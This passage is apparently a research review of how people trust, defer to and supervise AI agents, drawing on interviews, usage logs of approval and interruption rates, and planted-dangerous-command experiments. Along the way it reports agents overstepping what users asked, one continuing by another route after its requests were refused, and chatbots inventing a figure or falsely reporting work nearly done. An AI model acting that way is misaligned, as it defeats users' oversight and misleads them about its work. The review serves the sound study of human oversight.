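The evidence linking attributed intelligence to deference still comes largely from comparing people who differ in how intelligent they think the AI is. Such comparisons can mislead. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that people who saw the chatbot as more human also trusted it more, but making it more human did not raise trust overall. Kadambi and colleagues provide better evidence that competence causes trust, but they changed both how well the chatbot performed and what people believed about it, and they measured trust with ratings. A stronger test would give everyone the same advice, change only how intelligent they think its source is, and count how often they defer. It would need to change that belief by much more than a short video can.

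Trivia questions may also understate the importance of attributed feeling. Whether ChatGPT can feel hope has no obvious bearing on whether to trust its answer about the population of Germany, but Colombatto and colleagues point out that it might matter more for advice about relationships or mental health. Coding is more like the quiz in this respect, but drafting a condolence letter or replying to an angry customer may not be.

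The biggest difference between an adviser and an agent is that an adviser only offers an answer, while an agent acts. A programmer who approves a command often has no alternative in mind, and so relies on the agent without deferring to it. Refusing a command is also more disruptive because it may stop the whole job, whereas participants in the population quiz could keep their own answer with a single keystroke. That disruption should make people accept more from an agent than from an adviser, but the risk of deleting a database should make them accept less. No participant in these experiments faced a decision with that kind of risk.

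Attributing feelings to an agent might also affect how people oversee it in ways that advice-taking experiments do not measure. Gray and colleagues found that people were more reluctant to harm characters they saw as more capable of feeling. A user who suspects that an agent can suffer might hesitate to interrupt it or shut it down, even while rejecting its advice about the code.

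## Interviews and observation of people who work with agents

The experiments left out people who do their own jobs with an agent, sometimes for months, and deal with its mistakes. Interviewers and observers can reach them. These studies have small samples, and researchers often choose participants for variety, so the findings show which reactions occur but not how common each one is.

### Names, pronouns and a "soul"

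In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied an agent they call Team Agent, which belongs to a whole team instead of one person. It worked in the chats, documents and bug trackers of a large technology company, where it answered questions, filed bugs and scheduled meetings, often without anyone asking. Its developers had instructed it to be friendly and social so that people would treat it as a teammate. More than 20 teams used it over five months. In June and July 2026, the researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 teams, most of them software engineers. Eight had used the agent for at least three months, and eight for a month or less.

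One team gave the agent a name and female pronouns and spoke of its "soul". Another participant said that after an engineering lead told the agent to stop talking in a public channel, it messaged the lead privately to ask for such criticism in private next time. The participant concluded, "It has a feeling." By contrast, one participant said that teammates are humans and Team Agent is not, and another had never imagined that it would try to be a friend. Several compared it to someone or something junior, such as a "talkative intern", a "failing apprentice" or a puppy.

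The remark about feeling followed a single message, so it is not evidence that users attribute more feeling to agents over months. It may also have been a joke or a figure of speech. Peters found the same ambiguity in survey answers about conscious chatbots.

People's views of the agent's nature did not match their views of its usefulness. The participant who rejected the word "teammate" also called the agent a "lifesaver". A member of the team that had named its agent trusted it more because its social manner seemed to show that it understood the team, but also called it a "black box". When "she" agreed to respond less often, this person had no idea where in the agent's memory the change was stored. Interviews conducted afterward cannot show whether naming the agent increased the team's trust or the team named it because they already liked it.

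Many participants thought that an agent should earn its freedom to act, as a new employee does. One team treated the agent as a new hire and gave it low-stakes tasks in the team's own chat, where they could correct its mistakes. One participant learned early "not to trust it" and began ignoring it, and another felt the need to watch everything it did. This is roughly the gradual growth of trust that Muir described, but the agent's uneven abilities interfered with it. The agent found a bug in a way that one participant thought no human would have tried. It also left mistaken comments all over shared documents and tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs. Human colleagues rarely combine such skill with such poor judgement, so people who judged the agent as they would a colleague risked trusting it with too much after a success or too little after a blunder.

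Comparing an agent to a person does not necessarily weaken oversight, since the team that thought of its agent as a new hire supervised it like one. But an agent's social presence could weaken oversight even among people who did not trust it. One participant described a "bystander effect" in the team chat. When someone asked for help and the agent reacted, colleagues assumed somebody was handling it and stayed silent, even though the agent was not helping.

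Qadri and colleagues interviewed each person only once, so their interviews cannot show how any individual's trust changed over five months. They also deliberately recruited some people with good opinions of the agent and some with bad ones, which means the interviews cannot show what share of employees would call an agent "she".

### Saying that an agent "understands"

Programmers constantly say that an agent understands, forgets or wants something, and an interviewer could mistake this for belief in a mind. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) distinguishes three attitudes to such language. Some researchers reject mental terms for language models or urge great caution with them. Others define each term as something measurable, such as a score on a personality test, and then measure it. Ververs and colleagues take a third view,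 that human terms are a practical way to talk about how these systems behave, and possibly the only one. They use such terms for agents but state that this implies no philosophical position, and they conclude that agents are tools.

Mental terms are useful because they help people predict what an agent will do, as in Dennett's intentional stance. A developer who says "it doesn't understand the data model" is warning a colleague about which mistakes to expect, and may have no opinion about whether the agent has a mind.

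The pragmatic view also complicates Ververs and colleagues' question about "togetherness", a term from pair programming, in which two people write code at one computer. Togetherness means that each partner knows how the other understands the product, the goal and the process. Among 140 agent users who could compare agents with human partners, about as many had reached their best togetherness with an agent as with a human. Those who reached it with an agent may see agents as partners with minds, or may only find that the agent usually does what they meant. To find out, an interviewer would have to ask them whether the agent really understands or whether "understands" is just a convenient word.

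### What developers hand over

Ververs and colleagues also studied how developers divide work between themselves and an agent. They first analysed blog posts and a recorded coding session, mostly from 2025, by four early adopters: Mitchell Hashimoto, Armin Ronacher, Peter Steinberger and Simon Willison. All four delegated much implementation work but kept decisions about purpose, architecture and quality for themselves. They also considered themselves fully accountable for the result, whoever had written the code.

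In August and September 2026, the researchers asked a wider group to rate who should do each of 19 tasks, on a scale from 1 (the human alone) to 5 (the agent alone). They analysed answers from 242 people, of whom 171 used coding agents at least monthly and 69 did not.

| Task | Early adopters, 2025 | Agent users, 2026 | Non-users, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final judgement that a change is ready to ship | human | 1.71 | 1.30 |
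| Defining what counts as evidence that it works | human | 2.12 | 1.54 |
| Judging which information matters for a task | human | 2.75 | 1.85 |
| Reviewing a change for gaps and risks | shared | 3.01 | 2.54 |
| Splitting work into chunks a human can review | human | 3.21 | 2.35 |
| Implementing and checking with tests | agent | 3.72 | 2.41 |

*Average answers for six of the tasks in Ververs and colleagues*

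The early adopters selected the relevant information and split up the work themselves, while the agent users of 2026 thought that developers and agents should share these tasks. How the work is split up matters for oversight, because when an agent does it, the reviewer sees the change in the pieces that the agent produced.

The comparison does not show that anyone changed their mind between 2025 and 2026. The researchers inferred the 2025 positions from the writings of four prominent programmers, then compared them with other people's survey answers. They recruited the respondents through personal contacts and LinkedIn groups, and most of those who gave a country worked in Germany. They also asked who should do each task, so a respondent could say humans should make the final judgement and still merge changes without reading them.

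Users and non-users agreed almost unanimously that developers must be accountable for their agents' mistakes. But a developer can sincerely accept responsibility for code that nobody has read.

Respondents who used agents more also scored higher on a "trust index", with a correlation of 0.58. Like the larger developer surveys, this one cannot show whether use raised trust or trust encouraged use. The index averages agreement with four statements: that AI tools make the respondent more productive, that they are over-hyped (scored in reverse), that the respondent lets them do more as experience grows, and that for many tasks the respondent trusts them "more than I trust myself". Only the last statement is clearly about trust. Among agent users, 36% agreed with it and 47% disagreed.

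The statement about experience describes a change in the respondents themselves, and 68% of agent users agreed with it. They may have become more willing to delegate because they had practised, because the tools had improved, or both. Meanwhile, 58% worried about becoming too reliant on AI. This worry was about as common among heavy users as among light ones, so delegating more had apparently not reduced it.

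In response to another question, 154 people described in their own words how they would like to work with an agent. Most saw collaboration as part of particular steps, such as asking the agent questions about its prototype until they understood it, or taking its advice while keeping the final say. Others described an entire process as collaboration, including the parts where the agent worked alone. Fourteen gave personal preferences that had nothing to do with engineering, such as one person's wish to keep software a craft and another's hope never to write code again.

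Two colleagues who both say they "collaborate" with an agent may check its work very differently. One may discuss every design choice, while the other approves a plan and looks only at the result. They would look the same in a survey that measured how collaboratively people work with agents.

### Using a chatbot without trusting it

Willison's account and the advice-taking experiments suggest that people rely on AI more as they come to think it competent. Beacock and colleagues instead propose that people keep using AI because it makes them feel more capable. They call this a gain in agency, meaning a person's ability to shape the world around them. This is different from the "agency" that mind-perception questionnaires measure in machines.

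Researchers studied 51 daily chatbot users in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and July 2025. Participants recorded short videos about their use of AI, then gave interviews of about two hours in their homes or offices. The researchers later interviewed twelve of them again. Many participants thought AI had made them more effective at work, helped them understand their emotions or opened new possibilities in their lives.

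Serious failures often did not change how these people used AI. Rhonda (a pseudonym), a business owner, asked a chatbot to make a presentation for investors. It repeatedly reported that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it, partly because she believed it had helped her escape a religious cult. A medical student asked for investment advice and noticed only after a long conversation that the chatbot had invented a key figure. He laughed it off, saying, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place."

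Beacock and colleagues argue that Muir's account of gradually growing trust cannot explain this, because their participants were enthusiastic from the start and stayed so after serious errors. The researchers conclude that people mainly judged what AI did for them, and much less whether it deserved trust.

It can be sensible to keep using an unreliable tool. If a chatbot saves half an hour on each of nine jobs and wastes two hours on the tenth, its user is still two and a half hours ahead. Whether to check its work on each job is a separate decision, and the challenge to trust is less clear there. "Reliance" can mean returning to a tool or accepting what it produces, and these interviews are mainly about returning. The medical student's story is relevant to checking, though. He said he had never trusted the chatbot, yet he missed the invented figure for some time, and the experience did not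 make him more cautious. One case proves little, but it does show that someone who distrusts a chatbot may still not check its work.

Part of the disagreement may also be about what "trust" means. By Lee and See's definition, Rhonda still trusted her chatbot, even though it had failed badly on one job. She may have stopped trusting it for presentations while still trusting it overall.

The larger weakness is that Beacock and colleagues recruited people who already used chatbots every day. Anyone who had lost trust after an error and stopped using them was unlikely to be in the sample, so the interviews could make errors seem less important than they are. The participants were also early adopters who mainly used chatbots rather than agents. If a chatbot invents a figure, it does no harm until somebody acts on it, but an agent may act on the figure before anyone reads it. People may also be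 wrong about why they keep using something.

The interviews suggest that self-doubt is another source of deference. One participant, Lila, kept revising work emails with ChatGPT because she believed whatever it produced was better than anything she could write. More self-confident participants were more willing to abandon a chatbot that had got stuck. A programmer who doubts their own skill might therefore defer to an agent more than a confident colleague does, even if both rate the agent equally highly.

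### Objecting to an action that went well

A wish to keep control can also make people want more oversight of an agent they consider competent. When the students in the study by Pochampally and colleagues had OpenClaw email a professor, it sent the message without showing them a draft. All 20 objected to the lack of a confirmation step, although most rated the email as adequate or good. One student had explicitly told the agent to send the email but still thought the agent should have waited for a person to review the text.

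The researchers use the term "delegation regret" when a person accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without permission. It also appeared in a low-stakes task, where eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule as a file without mentioning it, although the schedule was useful.

High stakes alone did not produce the same reaction. In another task, the agent had to find the right version of an assignment and check that nothing was missing. A mistake could have meant submitting the wrong file for a grade, but the students could still check the agent's answer before handing anything in. Their desire for the agent to ask first was much weaker in this task (2.40 out of 5, against 4.65 for the email).

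The email's quality may explain some of the students' discomfort, because it had the lowest success rating, 3.70 out of 5, compared with at least 4.30 for the other tasks. Task order may also have had an effect, since everyone did the tasks in the same order. A version of OpenClaw that showed drafts might have prompted fewer complaints. But quality alone can't easily explain the strong demand for a preview, since even students who liked the email wanted one.

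After the session, 14 of the 20 students called OpenClaw more capable than an ordinary chatbot, and 18 called it riskier. So users can think an agent more competent and also want more oversight of it. But these students were newcomers. If delegation regret fades with practice, long-term users might switch off permission prompts because they no longer mind the agent acting alone, even if they think it no more competent than before. Nobody has yet followed the same users long enough to test this.

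Some employees whom Qadri and colleagues interviewed reacted similarly. Those who felt they had a say in adopting Team Agent were patient with its mistakes, while one who felt the company had "thrust" it on the team resented even its attempts to help.

### How developers supervise agents

Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 experienced developers use coding agents and surveyed another 99. "Vibing" here means letting an agent write software without carefully reviewing the code. Each observed developer worked on their own task for 45 minutes while thinking aloud. Nine, all working within their field of expertise, reviewed every change the agent made. Three others, working outside theirs, did not necessarily read the code, but they watched what the agent did and how the program behaved. The thirteenth used the agent only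 to explain existing code.

The split by expertise is striking even in such a small group. If expertise made no difference, there would be only about a 1 in 220 chance that the three people who skipped the code were the same three who worked on unfamiliar tasks. However, all three were also working on something with a visible interface, where they could see some mistakes without reading code. The observation cannot show whether expertise or the visible interface mattered more.

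Respondents to the 2026 survey by Ververs and colleagues described the opposite preference. For a task in an unfamiliar part of a system, where mistakes would not be obvious, 78% of agent users wanted to collaborate closely, which the survey described as requiring continuous attention. Only 34% wanted this for a familiar task that was easy to check. The survey respondents and the people discussed earlier are different groups, and a developer can watch an agent closely without reading its code. But the contrast between the groups gives some reason to doubt that people check most carefully where they say they would.

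It can make sense for developers to review less of the code they don't know well, even when that code is riskier. In the earlier example, 2% of changes contained an error that wasted ten hours, and a five-minute review saved an average of 7.2 minutes per change. Suppose that code was familiar, and that in unfamiliar code 5% of changes contain such an error, but a review takes fifteen minutes and catches only 20% of them. The review then saves an average of six minutes, less than it takes, so the developer is right to skip it. But errors will waste an average of half an hour per unread change, so the developer needs another kind of check, such as a good test suite or a colleague who knows the code.

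Much of the supervision that Huang and colleagues saw happened before the agent wrote anything. Two developers had plans of 70 or more steps, but neither let the agent carry out more than six at a time. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found the same emphasis on early supervision in interviews with 17 experienced developers, and identified four kinds of oversight: setting limits and instructions in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it as it works, and reviewing the result. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, discusses steering an agent as well as monitoring and later auditing it. A developer who reads less of the finished code may therefore have moved some of the effort to an earlier stage, which a record of reviews would not show.

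Some of the developers interviewed also took shortcuts, such as treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. This is safe only if the tests cover everything that matters. According to *Human Oversight of Coding Agents in Practice*, a blog post summarising the study, most participants never made a point of examining an agent's reasoning while it worked. They glanced at the logs or noticed that a job was taking unusually long. The post lists other shortcuts, including judging the code by the quality of the plan and trusting the agent in areas where the developer lacked expertise. The last resembles what Huang and colleagues observed.

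People who admit to shortcuts in an interview are probably telling the truth, since most would rather seem careful. Claims of careful review deserve more doubt. Huang and colleagues watched developers review code, but someone who reads every change for 45 minutes in front of researchers may skim the next one when alone. The three who skipped the code while being watched are unlikely to read more of it in private. The 99 survey respondents were relying on memory when they reported having to modify the agent's code about half the time on average. Huang and colleagues also recruited them from GitHub users active in AI projects, and only 6% of those invited responded.

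Researchers could test how accurately developers describe their checking by comparing their accounts with logs of the same developers' work. The logs would need to cover plans and test runs as well as approvals. Otherwise, a developer who had moved their checking to an earlier stage would look careless.

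## Usage records: how approval and interruption change with experience

Companies that run coding agents log how often users approve an action, stop the agent or turn off approval prompts. These logs record some of what interviews miss, including decisions that users have forgotten. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used them to compare Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. Experienced users let the agent act without approval in more of their sessions, but they also interrupted it more often. It is unclear whether this means better or worse oversight.

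### What the February study counted

The study measured experience by the number of sessions a person had run, and included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, roughly 20% of interactive sessions ran on full auto-approve, without any manual approval. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

The study counted interruptions per turn. A turn starts when Claude begins work on a prompt and ends when Claude finishes, Claude asks a question, or the user stops it. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%. The curve may flatten among the most experienced users, but there is too little data on them to be sure.

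Anthropic compared its own staff's sessions by month instead of by level of experience. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, and the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Claude rated how difficult each session was and whether it had succeeded.

The improvement may have justified all of that 39% fall in interventions. If the success rate rose from 30% to 60%, failures fell by 43%, so staff intervened about as often per failure as before. If it rose from 20% to 40%, failures fell by only 25%, so staff intervened less often per failure. Both calculations are rough because the success rate covers only the hardest tasks.

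### Watching the agent or letting it go

Anthropic interprets the two curves as a change of strategy. New users approve each action before it happens, so they rarely need to stop Claude halfway through a job. Experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong. Similarly, in a survey for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, mostly when it strayed from what they had asked for.

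Oversight may have weakened even if all these figures are right. An approval prompt stops the agent before it acts, while an interruption comes after it has started. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds and each instruction sets off around ten actions on average, so a user watching live may have only a few seconds to judge each action. They may react too late to stop the agent from deleting a file.

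This often does not matter, because the user can undo the change. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of actions by agents that customers had built on its models were irreversible. But a few irreversible actions can cause most of the harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the user had approved a prompt that did not make the command's effect clear. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, whatever the script contains. The reports show that damage happens with the prompts off, but not how often, because people don't report unwatched sessions that go well.

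Users often interrupt for reasons other than catching a mistake. Claude classified 500,000 interruptions for the February study and attributed 32% to users supplying missing technical context or corrections, 17% to Claude being slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% to users having already received enough help. Experienced users may interrupt more partly because they are less patient.

Experienced users may also have more reason to interrupt, because a user who has turned off approval prompts can no longer use them to refuse an action. Their turns may contain more actions too. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that each user prompt set off about five actions in sessions where the user seemed a novice at the task and about twelve where they seemed an expert. If new and experienced users differ in the same way, the rise in interruptions from 5% to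 9% of turns corresponds to a fall from 1 to 0.75 per 100 actions. This is only an illustration, because expertise at a task is not the same as experience with Claude Code.

A user can interrupt the agent more often while examining fewer of its actions. Suppose a new user and an experienced user each send 100 prompts. The new user's agent asks permission for 200 of its 500 actions, since reading a file needs no approval, and the user reads every request. The experienced user has turned off permission requests, watches 15 turns closely and does other work during the other 85.

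| | New user | Experienced user |
|---|---|---|
| Actions the agent takes | 500 | 1,200 |
| Actions the user examines | 200 (40%) | 180 (15%) |
| Turns the user interrupts | 5 | 9 |

*An invented example with 100 turns each*

The experienced user interrupts almost twice as often but sees actions only as they happen, and examines fewer of them if the new user reads all 200 approval requests. If the new user reads only 75 and clicks through the rest, both examine 15% of actions. If the new user reads fewer than 75, the experienced user examines a larger share. Which of them oversees the agent more closely therefore depends on how carefully people read approval requests.

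### Approving commands and rejecting plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting a job, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic concluded that many people approve prompts reflexively, and supported this with an experiment in which most of 1,053 paid testers approved a dangerous command.

The 97% figure alone does not show carelessness. If only one request in 200 deserves a refusal, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.5% of requests. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that an automated reviewer for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, approved 99.1% of the real requests in a sample of OpenAI's internal use. It also rejected 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. Most of the real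 requests were harmless, so the approval rate made the reviewer look less strict than it was.

People also refuse more often when an agent proposes more actions that should be refused. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment that included actions going beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on every action one at a time approved 40.3% of these, which is still a lot but far below 97%.

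Users' own accounts are better evidence of carelessness. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners reported becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts, and sometimes skipping review when short of time. One interviewee described refusing several requests, only for the agent to continue by another route, which can make refusing seem pointless.

In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) put the approval rate at 93%. Refusals had since fallen from 7% of prompts to 3%, which could mean that people were reading less carefully or that Claude was proposing fewer bad commands. The mix of users who still saw prompts was also changing. Anthropic had introduced auto mode in March, in which a second AI model reviews actions instead of the user. If the people most annoyed by prompts switched to it, the approval rate among the remaining users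 could have changed even if nobody's habits did.

The contrast between prompts and plans suggests that users pay more attention to what the agent is going to do than to individual commands. This would be sensible, since a plan is usually easier to understand than a shell command and the user can change it before the agent has wasted any work. Data from another source are consistent with this. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to share them. Presenting a finished plan made up 0.1% of all the agents' actions but was the last action in 14.7% of interrupted turns.

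But the higher rejection rate for plans does not prove that users pay closer attention to them. Suppose reading a plan takes two minutes and reading a command takes ten seconds. At the reported rates, users would read for nearly the same time per rejection, about 5.1 minutes for plans and 5.6 minutes for commands. Users who reject a plan may also just be asking for a different one, perhaps because they have had a better idea. People who ask for plans may be unusually careful or have unusually large jobs.

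The pattern in SWE-chat suggests that the logs might count a rejected plan as an interruption. If they do, this also affects the February curve, since experienced users could appear to interrupt more only because they ask for plans more often.

### Permission given once

The approval rate covers only the actions that still prompt the user for approval. In one snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, Trębacz and colleagues counted 10,000 Codex actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. Under manual approval, users would have seen prompts for the other 720.

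Users can further reduce the number of prompts by granting standing permissions. Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt, and that this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules allowed anything run through Python or Node, which in practice permits almost any command. About 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks off. OpenAI also found that a sizeable minority of its internal users allowed every command beginning with "python".

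A standing rule can be a considered decision. Someone who lets the agent run a code formatter without asking removes a prompt that would never have been informative. A rule that lets it run any Python code is riskier, because the user is approving programs the agent has not written yet. In the experiment on overreach, some participants set rules in advance for what the agent could do, could never do or had to ask about. Their rules blocked 31 of 245 overreaching actions and allowed 15, and the participants then approved 133 of the 199 they were asked about. As a result, 60% of the overreaching actions went ahead, compared with 40% among people who decided every case separately. Most of the difference came from what people approved when asked, since the rules allowed so few.

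### Who reaches 750 sessions

The February curves compare sessions at different levels of experience, and the mix of users changes from one level to the next. To reach 750 sessions between 19 September and the study's publication on 18 February, a user had to average about five Claude Code sessions a day, which few newcomers will ever do.

The auto-approve curve could rise even if nobody changed their habits. In a group of 100 new users, 20 might always use auto-approve and 80 never use it. If 16 of the 20 reach 750 sessions but only 24 of the 80 do, auto-approve rises from 20% of sessions to 40%. Auto-approve users could plausibly reach 750 sessions more often because they don't have to answer prompts, so they can run several agents at once and build up sessions faster. To rule out this explanation, Anthropic would have to follow the same users from their first sessions to their 750th.

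The most experienced users may also have auto-approved more because they were using a more trustworthy version of the agent. New users appear throughout the study period, but nobody could reach 750 sessions until late in it, when Claude Code had improved. Comparing new and experienced users in the same week would largely remove this difference in agent quality.

The kind of work also changed. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, according to Anthropic, while the combined share for writing and data analysis doubled to about 20%. People may watch an agent less closely when it drafts a document than when it repairs a server. Harder work, though, may need more human input, which Anthropic acknowledges could explain some of the extra interruptions. In agents that customers built on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions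 on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. If errors are more common in complex work, people are checking less where there are more errors to find, although approving every step also becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for approval unless the user changed the setting, so some of the rise in auto-approve may also come from people discovering an option they would have chosen on the first day. Anthropic mentions this possibility but also says the gradual rise suggests "a steady accumulation of trust". The logs don't measure trust or whether users attribute a mind to Claude. A user who thinks Claude reasons brilliantly, one who suspects it has feelings and one who is tired of approving each action could all leave the same record.

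### One company's figures

Anthropic has an interest in how people interpret these numbers. In February, it cited them as evidence that experienced users were watching and intervening, and argued against rules requiring people to approve every action. In August, it used the 97% approval rate to justify replacing most prompts with auto mode. The arguments are compatible, since someone can click through prompts and still watch the work, but both support the case for a product that asks for less approval. Anthropic also reports that business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests.

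The August announcement compared harm in real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged between May and June. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But these percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the systems flag. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, six of them seriously harmful, and the systems flagged all six in each mode, along with 89 harmless manual sessions and 244 harmless auto-mode sessions. The rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe.

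Anthropic acknowledges in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that analyses by AI labs often answer the lab's own questions. The company let three outside groups design studies of its usage data, though it collected the data for them.

Independent records only partly agree with Anthropic's February study. In the SWE-chat data, Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users. But Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, whereas Anthropic had found that it asked more often than users interrupted. The developers in SWE-chat are early adopters working on public projects, and about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool, so either set of figures could be unusual.

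From January to September 2026, the interruption rate in SWE-chat stayed roughly stable, while the share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code grew from under 20% to over 50%. The stable rate is consistent with the February curve, because new users kept joining and could have hidden a rise in interruptions among those who stayed.

Most visible corrections in SWE-chat came after the agent had finished its turn. About 46% of users' prompts corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure, ten times the rate of interruptions. A language model labelled the prompts and agreed with human labels only 79% of the time, so the exact figure is uncertain. Users objected about as often when the agent wrote nearly all the code as when people shared the writing. But code that agents wrote almost alone introduced 0.47 detectable security weaknesses per 1,000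 lines, against 0.15 for shared code. Perhaps users missed the additional weaknesses because they were judging whether the program worked and had not read the code.

Among people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code on GitHub, the change over time looks more like a loss of scrutiny. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4% of reviews as reviewers gained experience, and requests for changes fell by half.

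### After automatic approval became the default

The August switch to auto mode applied to subscribers who had not chosen another mode. By autumn, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* listed it as the built-in default for interactive terminal sessions in recent versions. Unlike the full auto-approve in the February study, auto mode lets the second model block an action.

SWE-chat extends a few weeks past the change and shows no obvious jump in interruptions. This is weak evidence, since early adopters had probably already chosen a mode and would have kept it. None of these records includes a comparison of the same users before and after the switch.

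The new default makes it possible to test the two readings, because people who join now never spend months answering prompts. If experienced users interrupted more only because they had turned the prompts off, newcomers in auto mode should interrupt at about the same rate as experienced users from the start. If people interrupt more because they learn to recognise when an agent is going wrong, newcomers should interrupt less at first and more as they gain experience. Researchers would need to record what each interruption prevented and whether it came before or after the damage. If they also asked users every month how well they thought the agent reasoned and whether they thought it felt anything, they could see whether either belief changed before the interruption rate did.

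## Controlled tests of whether people catch an agent's mistakes

Usage logs show which actions people approved, but seldom which ones they should have refused. Experimenters can instead plant a mistake and count how many people stop it. Some have planted a dangerous command among permission prompts, and others bugs in code.

### One dangerous command

In an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen had changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

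Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. About 17% of those who saw it early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had answered 50 or more prompts. Every tester saw a command that deserved a refusal, so harmless commands cannot explain this result, though they might explain the 97% approval rate in everyday use.

However, the testers had nothing of their own to lose if a command wiped the test environment. By the rule *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*, a check is not worth making when the loss is close to zero, so clicking through was a reasonable way to finish a paid session. People protecting their own repositories would probably do better, although people who know they are being evaluated may also take more care than they would alone. The setting clearly matters, since in the earlier experiment on user-written permission policies, people who decided case by case refused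 about 60% of the overreaching actions, perhaps because overreach came up often enough to keep them alert.

Anthropic also had a product to justify, since it published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default. An outside firm recorded the approvals, which reduces this concern, but Anthropic itself described the commands as "clearly dangerous". To check that description, independent programmers could read the same commands with no time pressure. Refusing nearly all of them would suggest that the testers' misses came from inattention, while refusing only half would mean that some commands were less clearly dangerous than Anthropic thought.

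The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to interpret. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and Anthropic did not say whether the firm randomized when the command appeared. Even with random timing, the comparison could mislead if the sessions had a time limit, because mainly fast clickers would reach the fiftieth prompt. For example, if 100 careful testers catch 29% of dangerous commands and 100 hasty ones catch 5%, the average early in the session is 17%. If the careful testers run out of time before prompt 50, the rate after that point is 5%, even though nobody has become less careful.

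A real fall within a session might also disappear overnight. Someone who is tired of prompts by late afternoon may read the first one carefully the next morning, or may start each day a little less careful than the last. Only the second pattern would produce a decline over months. To tell which occurs, researchers would need to test the same people over several weeks and plant a different command at a random point in each session.

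### Worse judgement or a readier yes

Psychologists use signal detection theory to study decisions based on uncertain evidence. It separates two reasons why people might catch fewer mistakes, using the hit rate, which is the share of dangerous commands a person refuses, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless commands the same person refuses. In the theory's simplest version, each command makes the reader suspicious to some degree. Dangerous commands arouse more suspicion on average, but some harmless ones look alarming and some dangerous ones look routine.

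Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the average suspicion that the two kinds of command arouse, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is the level of suspicion at which the person refuses. Someone with low sensitivity cannot tell the commands apart, while someone with a high criterion may notice that a command looks odd and approve it anyway. The formula for sensitivity is

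*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. For example, *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(17%) is −0.95. The criterion, measured from the average harmless command, is −*z*(false-alarm rate).

Anthropic did not publish the testers' false-alarm rate. For illustration, we assume it began at 3%, the share of all prompts that Claude Code users refuse in everyday use.

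| | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | 17% | 3% | 0.93 | 1.88 |
| Late, if false alarms stay at 3% | 5% | 3% | 0.24 | 1.88 |
| Late, if false alarms fall to 0.5% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.93 | 2.58 |

*The hit rates come from Anthropic's experiment, and the false-alarm rates are assumptions*

If false alarms stayed at 3%, the testers had become much worse at recognising dangerous commands. Shown one dangerous and one harmless command side by side, they would pick out the dangerous one about 74% of the time early on but only 57% later, close to the 50% expected from guessing. If false alarms fell to 0.5%, the testers could tell the commands apart as well as before and had only become more willing to approve them.

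The testers' answers to the harmless prompts would help decide between these explanations. If 100 testers each answered 20 harmless prompts late in their sessions, they would refuse about 60 of the 2,000 at the higher rate and about 10 at the lower rate, a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance.

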